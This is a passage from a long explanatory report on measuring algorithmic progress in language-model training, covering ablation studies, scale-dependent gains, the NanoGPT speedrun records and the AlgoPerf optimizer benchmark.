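|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Activation function | 1.17× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
| Normalising after to normalising before each operation | Where the model rescales its internal values | 1.87× |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | The formula for that rescaling | 1.09× |
| SGD to AdamW | Optimizer | 1.67× |
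| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of updates changes during training | under 1.05× |

No single change cuts compute by a factor of 2, and three changes account for most of the benefit. Some of the savings depend on the experimental set-up. The model processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with text length. The optimizer result also depends on training settings. SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, long seemed much worse than Adam for transformers, but researchers recently found that small batches and the right momentum narrow the gap.

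### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that several changes to the transformer saved less compute together than the product of their separate savings. Analysts often assume that savings multiply, so that a 2× saving and a 3× saving combine to 6×. The researchers compared a modern transformer with a "retro" one that used older forms of the activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate savings was 3.55×, but the measured saving was 1.33×. When they also included the earlier move from LSTMs to transformers, the product was 21.7× and the measured saving was 7.9×.

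They explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so testing it this way would overestimate how much engines had improved. Likewise, reverting one component of a modern transformer may reduce performance by more than that component contributed to progress.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The combined figures come from lines fitted through many training runs. Individual training curves instead give a saving of 2.7× for the modern transformer over the retro one, so the product of 3.55× overstates the saving by a factor of only 1.3.

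In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added improvements to a plain baseline, a small version of GPT-2, and found almost no shortfall. In a model with about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together saved 3.48×, compared with 3.65× from multiplying their separate savings. In a model with about 110 million parameters, they saved 1.80×, compared with 1.92×. Adding parts to an old model is a different test from removing them from a modern one, and the car analogy applies only to removal. Multiplying savings from ablations is therefore risky, but there is no standard discount to apply.

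The combined saving also fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as improvements that help at every scale, and both still helped in the larger model, but less. Two forms of attention designed to use fewer resources did better in the larger model. Their gains rose from 0.67 and 0.52, which means they needed more compute than the baseline, to 0.93 and 0.96, which is close to parity.

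These last two values are doubtful. Both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the definition Sanderson and colleagues use. They also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although a full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge. Short runs at two model sizes cannot establish a trend, but they show that a saving measured at one scale may not hold at another.

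### LSTMs against transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in its input. To see how the difference between them changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and modern and retro transformers with 1.6 to 29 million.

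They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. At each of 11 model widths they ran short trials with eight learning rates, then fitted a formula that sets the rate for every size. They also checked that the LSTM was a reasonable representative of its kind. One layer worked better than two, and leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered a test model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

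Finally, they subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, C:

| Design | Loss above the irreducible level |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |

The two transformers have similar exponents, so the compute saved by the four newer components changes little with scale. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level (the total loss of 5.3 used in the ablations), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

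The result applies to the LSTM as developers used it before 2017, and newer recurrent networks behave differently. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a redesigned LSTM with dense transformers in 672 training runs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The new design reached any given loss with less compute, over a compute range of almost five orders of magnitude. Beck and colleagues include the design's developers, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their runs were far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues.

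### How a gain can grow with scale

Power laws with different exponents give a saving that depends on the size of the run. Let the loss above the irreducible level be a × C^−α for the old method and b × C^−β for the new one. The new method matches an old run of size C with some smaller amount of compute, C′:

a × C^−α = b × C′^−β

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β).

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

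f(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute C. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as C increases.

If α = 0.05, β = 0.06 and the two methods perform equally well at a budget C₀, the formula becomes f(C) = (C/C₀)^(1/6). When the old method's budget is a million times C₀, the gain is 10, so the new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute.

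The answer is different if the comparison starts from a run of the new method. To match a run that uses a million times C₀, the old method needs (10⁶)^(0.06/0.05) = 10^7.2 times C₀, about 16 times as much compute.

| Method | Compute (multiples of C₀) | Reducible loss (share of its value at C₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| New | 100,000 | 0.50 |
| New | 1,000,000 | 0.44 |
| Old | about 16,000,000 | 0.44 |

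Both factors are correct. They differ because they compare the methods at different losses, and the gain is larger at the lower loss. Researchers who publish a multiplier for a scale-dependent method therefore have to state whether it refers to the old method's compute budget or the new method's.

Below C₀, the new method needs more compute than the old one. At a thousandth of C₀ it needs about three times as much, so a researcher who tested it only on small models would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a limit on compute can therefore slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

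*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of exponent as a multiplier that increases with a model's total compute. Under that description, the same published method benefits a developer with a large compute budget more than one with a small budget.

### Why the measured rate depends on the reference method

Suppose a developer adopts the new method from the example at C₀, never improves it, and increases compute by a factor of 4.1 every year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. An analyst who compares each year's model with the old method will find that the new method's compute savings grow by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or 1.33, every year. This looks like algorithmic progress of 33% a year, but the rate would be zero if the analyst used the new method as the baseline.

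Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The rate of progress is about 63% a year against LSTMs but 0% against dense transformers, because the gain over dense transformers stays at 2×. Progress measured against an old baseline can therefore remain fast for years without anyone improving on current methods.

This creates a problem for estimates based on published models. Compute has grown steadily, so researchers who use a formula with a date in it can credit new inventions with gains that come from an old invention becoming more useful as compute grows. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their work on a common scale for benchmarks. For their main estimate, they assume that better methods shift the line relating capability to compute without making it steeper. To test this, they would need to measure how much capabilities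 improve at several very different compute budgets, which they leave to future work.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identify is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the Kaplan recommendation partly to small test models and to the omission of embedding parameters.

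At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With their constants, the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The predicted loss is 2.22 under the Kaplan rule and 2.12 under the Chinchilla rule, which could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

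Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, then worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. Their formula gives these savings:

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOPs) | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

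The two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOPs and differ above and below that. Nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan rule. Gundlach and colleagues say that the recipe behind many models is unclear, and that the calculation is not evidence of what caused past progress.

### Where the 3,360× comes from

Extending the fitted lines to the 2023 budget and combining them with the other gains produces a total of about 3,360× relative to an LSTM:

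| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The factors multiply, so their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The first two rows together account for 88% of the total. Most of the last row comes from mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They took a 2× gain from earlier papers instead.

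The total corresponds to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the rest could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions, or an error in the exponents.

As in the worked example, the gain depends on which model's budget is fixed. If the transformer's budget is 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the published fits for the LSTM and the retro transformer give a gain of about 1,400×, close to the 1,309× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the first two rows. If that is the LSTM's budget, the same fits give only about 230×. The headline total is therefore best read as how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 transformer.

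The gains are far smaller with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, algorithmic progress over the period could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of their results. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

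### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near the scale at which the 352× gap applies. By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The fits use only results above 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the LSTM's exponent is estimated from roughly one order of magnitude of compute. The 2023 budget is five orders of magnitude larger than the largest LSTM run, and an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the 2023 transformer, three orders of magnitude more than that budget. Even the 29× gap probably involves some extrapolation, since the fitted LSTM line reaches the relevant threshold only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

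Small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. This range includes the 22,000× from published models but is too wide to confirm it. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress across the whole range, so that finding is more robust than the total.

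Tuning could also affect the exponents. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate but took most other settings from earlier work on small LSTMs, including a 32-token limit on how far back in the text the error signal travels. They accept that extensive tuning at every scale might give the LSTM a better exponent, which would shrink the gap.

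For 2017 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives transformers a gain of about 77× over LSTMs. Results from larger models also support a substantial gain, but perhaps a smaller one. Sanderson and colleagues calculated a gain of 20× to 50× from translation results in the original transformer paper, though the comparison is approximate because the older systems there were not plain LSTMs. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. One on speech found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while others found little difference between architectures.

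The constant 2× estimate for the gain from mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, may be too low. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOPs, and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total gain to roughly 12,000×, nearly all of it dependent on scale.

The experiments leave out two major sources of progress, since every model trained on the same kind of text and none went through post-training. In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers the result substantial but not decisive evidence for scale dependence, because it rests on one paper and a very long extrapolation. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain that, but better data can.

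Progress at small scale may also have been faster than these ablations suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

### A single multiplier as a misspecified model

The usual definition of effective compute treats algorithmic progress as one number. In the notation of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T through their product:

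C = A × T.

Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T at any run size. The paper, published in September 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues' results show this model is misspecified, meaning that its form is wrong and not just its value of A. It calls their evidence conclusive, which is too strong for exponents measured on such small models. But the argument depends only on gains varying with scale, not on the total of 3,360×.

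As an extreme alternative, the paper offers

C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 achieves nothing, because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Under the single-multiplier model, capability would have reached 100,000.

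The two models agree as long as compute stays ahead of algorithms, so data from a period of rapid growth in compute may not distinguish them. Their forecasts differ greatly for a developer whose compute stops growing, including one that uses AI to automate its research. Better algorithms can keep raising capability indefinitely under the first model, but only up to T² under the second.

The paper also gives a reason why the second model might not always hold. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year, which gave them little incentive to look for methods suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods, as some academic laboratories already do, and find more of them. The historical record would then understate how much progress is possible without more compute.

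The paper's main calibration still uses a single multiplier that grows 3× a year at every scale. The paper calls for replacing it with estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would separate the effect of better algorithms on capability from the effect of more compute.

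## Wall-clock time and the NanoGPT speedrun

Retraining can show how many FLOPs a new method saves, but developers who rent chips pay by the hour, and a new method often changes how many FLOPs the chips perform per second.

### Why fewer FLOPs can take longer

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours at 50% utilisation. A researcher finds a method that reaches the same loss with 20% fewer FLOPs, but its operations suit the chips less well and utilisation drops to 35%. On the same chips,

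new time ÷ old time = 0.80 × (0.50 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.14,

so the run takes about 114 hours. Measured in FLOPs, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, yet anyone who adopts it loses 14 hours. It would break even at a utilisation of 40%.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared models by parameter count, FLOPs and speed, and found that the ranking often depended on the measure. Among image classifiers, for example, EfficientNets had some of the best accuracy for a given number of FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed. EfficientNet's designers had used an automated search that optimised for FLOPs.

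Memory traffic is one cause of such reversals, since fetching numbers from memory takes far longer than multiplying them on current hardware. Setting most of a model's weights to zero can greatly reduce the theoretical FLOP count, but the chip processes the scattered remaining weights inefficiently. Splitting a large matrix into smaller ones can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still make the computation slower on a graphics chip, because the chip's software works best on one large multiplication.

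Some work also has to happen in sequence. A transformer's layers run one after another, while many calculations within a layer can run at the same time. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider, shallower one that had a similar number of parameters and FLOPs. The deep model was clearly the better choice when judged by parameters or FLOPs, but had no clear advantage when judged by milliseconds per image.

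Communication adds further delays. Chips that train one model together have to combine their updates at every step, and may sit idle while waiting for each other. Low-precision arithmetic, by contrast, saves time without reducing the number of FLOPs.

Wall-clock time depends on the hardware, the software and the programmer's skill, so Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure of efficiency. A contest in which everyone uses the same machine removes the differences in hardware, which are the largest.

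### The rules of the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It started from llm.c, a program that Andrej Karpathy used to reproduce GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The reproduction took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants must match its validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. This loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8% for the correct token.

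The project's own page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, listed three rules in October 2025:

- Contestants may not change the stream of training or validation text, although they may change how much of it the model processes at once.
- Loss varies from run to run, so they have to submit enough runs to show that the average is at or below 3.28, at a significance level of p < 0.01.
- They may not use extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but add more than half an hour of preparation.

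The November 2024 rules, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* entry, also limited models to 124 million active parameters per token. The October 2025 list omits this limit. The limit never prevented contestants from adding large lookup tables, because each token uses only a few rows of a table.

Contestants do not need the statistical test if they change only the implementation and not the machine learning. In 2025, records 22 to 25 qualified for this exemption, but later tests showed that at least two of them, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281, above the 3.28 target. Keller Jordan, the project's founder, let the records stand. He thinks his own change to the constants for 8-bit arithmetic, made when he re-timed record 21, was the likely cause.

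The table shows some of the steps since 2024. The later times come from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

| Date | Main change | Record before | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min |
| October 2024 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 min | 12.0 min |
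| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over long texts | 7.2 min | 5.03 min |
| May 2025 | Overlapping communication with computation | 179.4 s | 178.7 s |
| 2026 | 8-bit arithmetic in more layers, smaller attention vectors | 73.8 s | 67.8 s |
| October 2026 | Hints from a lookup table | 39.9 s | 6.7 s |

### How much of the saving is in FLOPs

These records mix changes that reduce FLOPs with changes that only make the chips work faster. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach tried to separate the two. He had two AI models, Claude and Codex, estimate the training tokens and FLOPs behind each record, then compared the fall in FLOPs with the fall in time. The reduction in FLOPs explained nearly all of the time saved. Other changes sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, although the gap between the fall in FLOPs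 and the fall in time was larger in a parallel contest for a 350-million-parameter model.

The project's own figures allow a rough check that does not rely on an AI model's estimates. With the number of active parameters roughly fixed, training FLOPs scale with the number of tokens. The record run in November 2024 took 7.8 minutes and used 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for llm.c, so it used 5.9 times fewer tokens and took 5.8 times less time. By October 2025 the run used 13.7 times fewer tokens than llm.c and was about 19 times faster, which leaves a factor of 1.4 that the reduction in tokens does not explain. Part of that factor also comes from using fewer FLOPs, because contestants had removed some layers and shortened the span of text that most attention layers cover.

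The factor of 1.1 understates the gains from engineering work. In October 2024, two consecutive records cut the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, a factor of 1.27, by spreading Muon's extra calculations across the chips and upgrading PyTorch. Neither change affected what the model learned. If the FLOP estimates are right, other changes must have lowered the chips' effective speed, and the factor of 1.1 is the net effect of those losses and the engineering gains.

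Gundlach also used Claude to sort the records into categories such as architecture, optimizer and systems. Architecture changes contributed the most. He checked a sample of the labels and found them fair, but many records combine several changes, and Claude had to assign each record to a single category.

He estimates a yearly rate of 1.6× by spreading a total gain of roughly 30× over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, on the assumption that llm.c represents the methods of 2019. The contest produced that gain in less than two years, which would be about 6.5× a year. The lower rate describes the field better if contestants mostly caught up with research that others had already published.

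Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments imply a similar rate, 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023, for models with around 10¹⁸ training FLOPs. Gundlach calls the match "suspiciously close". But for 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate gives 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun tricks fail at larger sizes or help only on this benchmark, and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

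### Where the ideas came from

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied much the same records in April 2026, but to find out how original the improvements were. It wanted a baseline for judging AI agents that do research. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

METR's researcher used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to go through the code and description of every record and classify each by depth and origin. Depth ranged from "shallow" (such as adjusting a setting or upgrading a library) through "moderate" and "deep" to "breakthrough". Origin described whether contributors had imported the idea from a paper or library, adapted it substantially, or invented it for the speedrun.

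Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to about 32, so imports account for more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper changes added only a further factor of about 1.5. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from inventions.

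This supports Gundlach's decision to average over seven years. The early records came largely from applying, in a few months, what researchers had already learned since GPT-2. The later records better reflect the current pace of discovery, and their gains were much smaller. The time fell from about three minutes to 1.43 in the 14 months to March 2026, a speedup of about 1.9× a year.

Another weakness of both analyses is that they relied on an AI model to label records and did not use ablations to check the labels. Even the code can mislead a reader about what a record did. For example, an AI agent contributing to the contest found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months.

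The published history also leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show how much effort an improvement took. In a July follow-up, METR (2026) estimated very roughly, from two interviews with frequent contributors, that each further 1% speedup took around 16 hours of work. A record time of 1.43 minutes includes neither that labour nor the computing time for failed experiments.

### Gains made before the contest began

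The contest started after much of the available speed-up had already happened, which may explain why non-FLOP improvements played a small role. By 2024, llm.c already included FlashAttention, which saves time and makes longer texts and larger models practical, and "fused" operations, which avoid unnecessary memory reads and writes.

Gundlach estimated the earlier gains from the cost of training GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training it in 2019 cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Over that period, the price of a FLOP at peak speed fell about 11-fold. Karpathy's run also needed about a third of the FLOPs, thanks to better data and to a training set large enough that he did not have to repeat it. Removing both effects from the higher 2019 figure gives

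$50,000 ÷ 11 ÷ 3 ≈ $1,515

$1,515 ÷ $672 ≈ 2.25.

The remaining factor of 2.25 is the estimate for improvements outside FLOPs, chiefly higher utilisation.

This figure is a residual, so it includes the errors in every other number. OpenAI did not publish how many times GPT-2 passed over its training data, and estimates include 12, 20 and 100. Gundlach assumed 10. He rejected 20 partly because it would imply that non-FLOP progress had gone backwards, which assumes part of the answer. He acknowledges that prices and the number of passes could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain could be negligible or fairly large.

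The hardware figure is also open to question. Gundlach uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, twice the 989 trillion in the European Commission's example. The chip reaches the higher peak only with 8-bit numbers or with zeros arranged in a particular pattern. If the peak is 989 trillion, the price of a FLOP fell only about 5.5-fold, and the residual doubles to 4.5.

Other estimates suggest the contribution could be much larger. METR's April study cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that puts the total speed-up in training GPT-2 since 2019 at 707× on fixed hardware, including gains from faster number formats and FlashAttention. Gundlach's total is about 75×, measured as a reduction in cost. Both find that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, so most of the ninefold difference between the totals probably comes from different estimates of how much faster the same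 hardware now runs.

Karpathy has since lowered the cost again. In January 2026, he reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says the cost has fallen 600× in total, or 2.5× a year, but that includes cheaper hardware. Dividing 600× by the 5.5-fold or 11-fold fall in the price of a FLOP leaves roughly 50× to 110×, or 1.8× to 2.0× a year, for algorithms, data and software combined.

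### Whether the tricks work elsewhere

Jordan agrees that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Others have already spread to very large models. For example, METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

Two tests suggest that most of the early gains carried over to somewhat larger models. Contributors scaled up the October 2024 method to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, for $233 instead of the $576 that Karpathy's method needed. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 3.4 to 3.8 for the small model's training time. In January 2025, Jordan applied the accumulated methods to the 350-million-parameter contest and cut its time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 12, compared with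 15 for the small model. Both larger models are hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones.

Another contest has a rule meant to discourage tricks that work at only one model size. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, contributors to Karpathy's nanochat project compete to surpass GPT-2 in the least time, and their changes must work across models of different depths.

The fixed target creates a similar risk. Dehghani and colleagues point out that reaching a given quality faster with one model doesn't guarantee a speedup with another model, or even at a slightly higher quality. For instance, reducing the learning rate early can bring a model to a modest target sooner but leave it worse off if training continues. Several speedrun records also include changes tailored to the test. One extends the attention window during validation, another rules out impossible token sequences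 when calculating the validation loss, and a third adjusts a limit to match the number of documents in FineWeb batches. The rules allow these changes, but they may help little when training on other text.

Noise can look like a small gain. When METR ran AI agents on the speedrun for its July study, the agents kept whichever version scored best, and re-testing showed that the raw scores overstated their progress. The apparent improvements by two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared. METR's copy of the starting record also ran slightly slower than the official time, which METR attributes to noise and differences between machines.

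### When a record takes seconds

What the clock includes matters more as records get shorter. The first time a user ran the October 2025 record, compiling the program took about seven minutes, three times as long as the training run, but the official time excluded compilation. In early 2025, the organisers banned a compiler setting and started timing ten steps that had not counted before. After these changes, record 21 went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes with the same algorithm.

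The ten steps added 0.85 seconds. A fixed overhead of that size is about 0.5% of a three-minute run but 13% of a 6.7-second run. Gundlach expects start-up and data loading to distort the times increasingly, and recommends measuring FLOPs and the amount of training data instead.

The October 2026 record raises a harder problem. Brunborg used the machine's mostly idle CPUs to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that occur only a few times in that text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

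The result meets the loss target, but it does so using a model together with a large table of text statistics. Building the table requires counting and memory rather than floating-point arithmetic, so a total of training FLOPs would exclude most of that work. Whether this is a better way to train language models depends on whether the hints still help at larger sizes and on tasks other than predicting web text.

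The answer changes the measured rate. Training time fell about 400-fold between the 45-minute baseline and Brunborg's record. That would be about 2.4× a year instead of 1.6× if spread over the seven years since GPT-2, as in Gundlach's calculation.

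## AlgoPerf and the cost of tuning

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun can change the model, the optimizer and the settings in a single record, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the gain. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a benchmark, AlgoPerf, that fixes the model and the hardware and times only the training algorithm. The training algorithm consists of the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the protection against overfitting and the method of choosing hyperparameters.

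### Why claims of faster optimizers are hard to trust

AdamW, which scales the update to each parameter separately, has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Researchers often report that a new optimizer trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast, yet few developers have switched. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many of these gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Against carefully tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

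These factors measure savings in training tokens, not time. The best alternatives, including Muon, do extra matrix arithmetic at every step, which can make each step up to 10% longer even in a good implementation. With a 10% overhead, a 1.1-fold saving in tokens would save no time.

Giving every optimizer the same settings can also make a comparison unfair, because optimizers work best with different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) is about 0.6 for Lion, a relative of AdamW, and about 0.1 for AdamW itself. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate, batch size and numerical precision, and recommends a comparable tuning budget for each optimizer.

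Even careful studies have produced conflicting rankings of optimizers. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces noise in the updates, while Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per update, whereas Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi did their most extensive tuning with at most 100,000.

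A comparison between optimizers can also depend on whether they are retuned for the length of training. In the run logs for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, SOAP beats AdEMAMix on long runs if both optimizers keep the settings that worked on short ones. Retuning a single momentum setting for the longer runs changes the result.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, reports training an image classifier with AdamW on two schedules, of 186,666 and 233,333 steps. Both runs ended with almost the same error. A researcher who uses a new optimizer on the shorter schedule to match a published result from the longer one could therefore report a 1.25-fold speed-up, even though AdamW would have achieved the same speed-up on the shorter schedule.

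A small change to the model can also reverse a comparison between optimizers. On a standard image classifier, an older optimizer called Nesterov momentum had an error of 3.8%, against 4.1% for AdamW. After a small change to one block of the network, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's barely changed. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%.

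### What AlgoPerf fixes

AlgoPerf consists of several workloads, each with its own dataset, model, target and time budget. The 2023 design had eight. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which adds a language model and runs on four Nvidia A100 chips.

| Task | Model | Validation target | Base budget (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
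| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRM | Loss of 0.124 | 2.5 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | Image similarity of 0.724 | 0.8 |
| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 13.9 |
| Classifying images | Vision transformer | 22.7% errors | 17.9 |
| Recognising speech | Conformer | 8.6% of words wrong | 12.1 |
| Recognising speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% of words wrong | 10.3 |
| Predicting molecular properties | Graph neural network | Mean average precision of 0.281 | 3.1 |
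| Predicting text | Transformer | Perplexity of 22.3 | 8.9 |
| Translating | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 4.5 |

Timing stops when the model reaches the validation target. To set the original targets, Dahl and colleagues tried four standard optimizers with 200 configurations each, retrained the best configuration 20 times and took the median result. Each target is roughly what a standard method achieves after a long search, and submissions have to reach it with far less tuning.

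A submission may change the rule for updating parameters, the learning-rate schedule, the selection of training examples and the batch size. It may prepare the model for evaluation, for instance by averaging recent versions of it. It may not change the model or the data processing, or install faster low-level code for the chips. It may set only the batch size separately for each workload. Code that recognises a workload and loads the best settings for it breaks the rules.

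Submissions compete on one of two tracks:

- On the external-tuning track, entrants supply a range of values for each hyperparameter or a short list of configurations. The organisers try several on each workload and count only the fastest. The 2023 design allowed 20 trials, and the first competition cut this to five.
- On the self-tuning track, entrants supply one configuration for every workload, or a program that tunes itself while the clock runs. The time budget is longer, currently 1.5 times the base budget.

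### From finishing times to a score

Averaging raw times across workloads would let the longest ones dominate, and a submission that misses a target has no time to average. AlgoPerf uses performance profiles instead. For each factor τ, the profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which a submission reached the target within τ times the fastest submission's time. The score is the area under the profile, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

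score = 1 ÷ (τ_max − 1) × ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, from τ = 1 to τ_max.

Dahl and colleagues set τ_max to 4, so a submission that takes more than four times as long as the fastest gets no credit.

Suppose two invented submissions, A and B, have these training times in hours:

| Workload | A | B | A ÷ fastest | B ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
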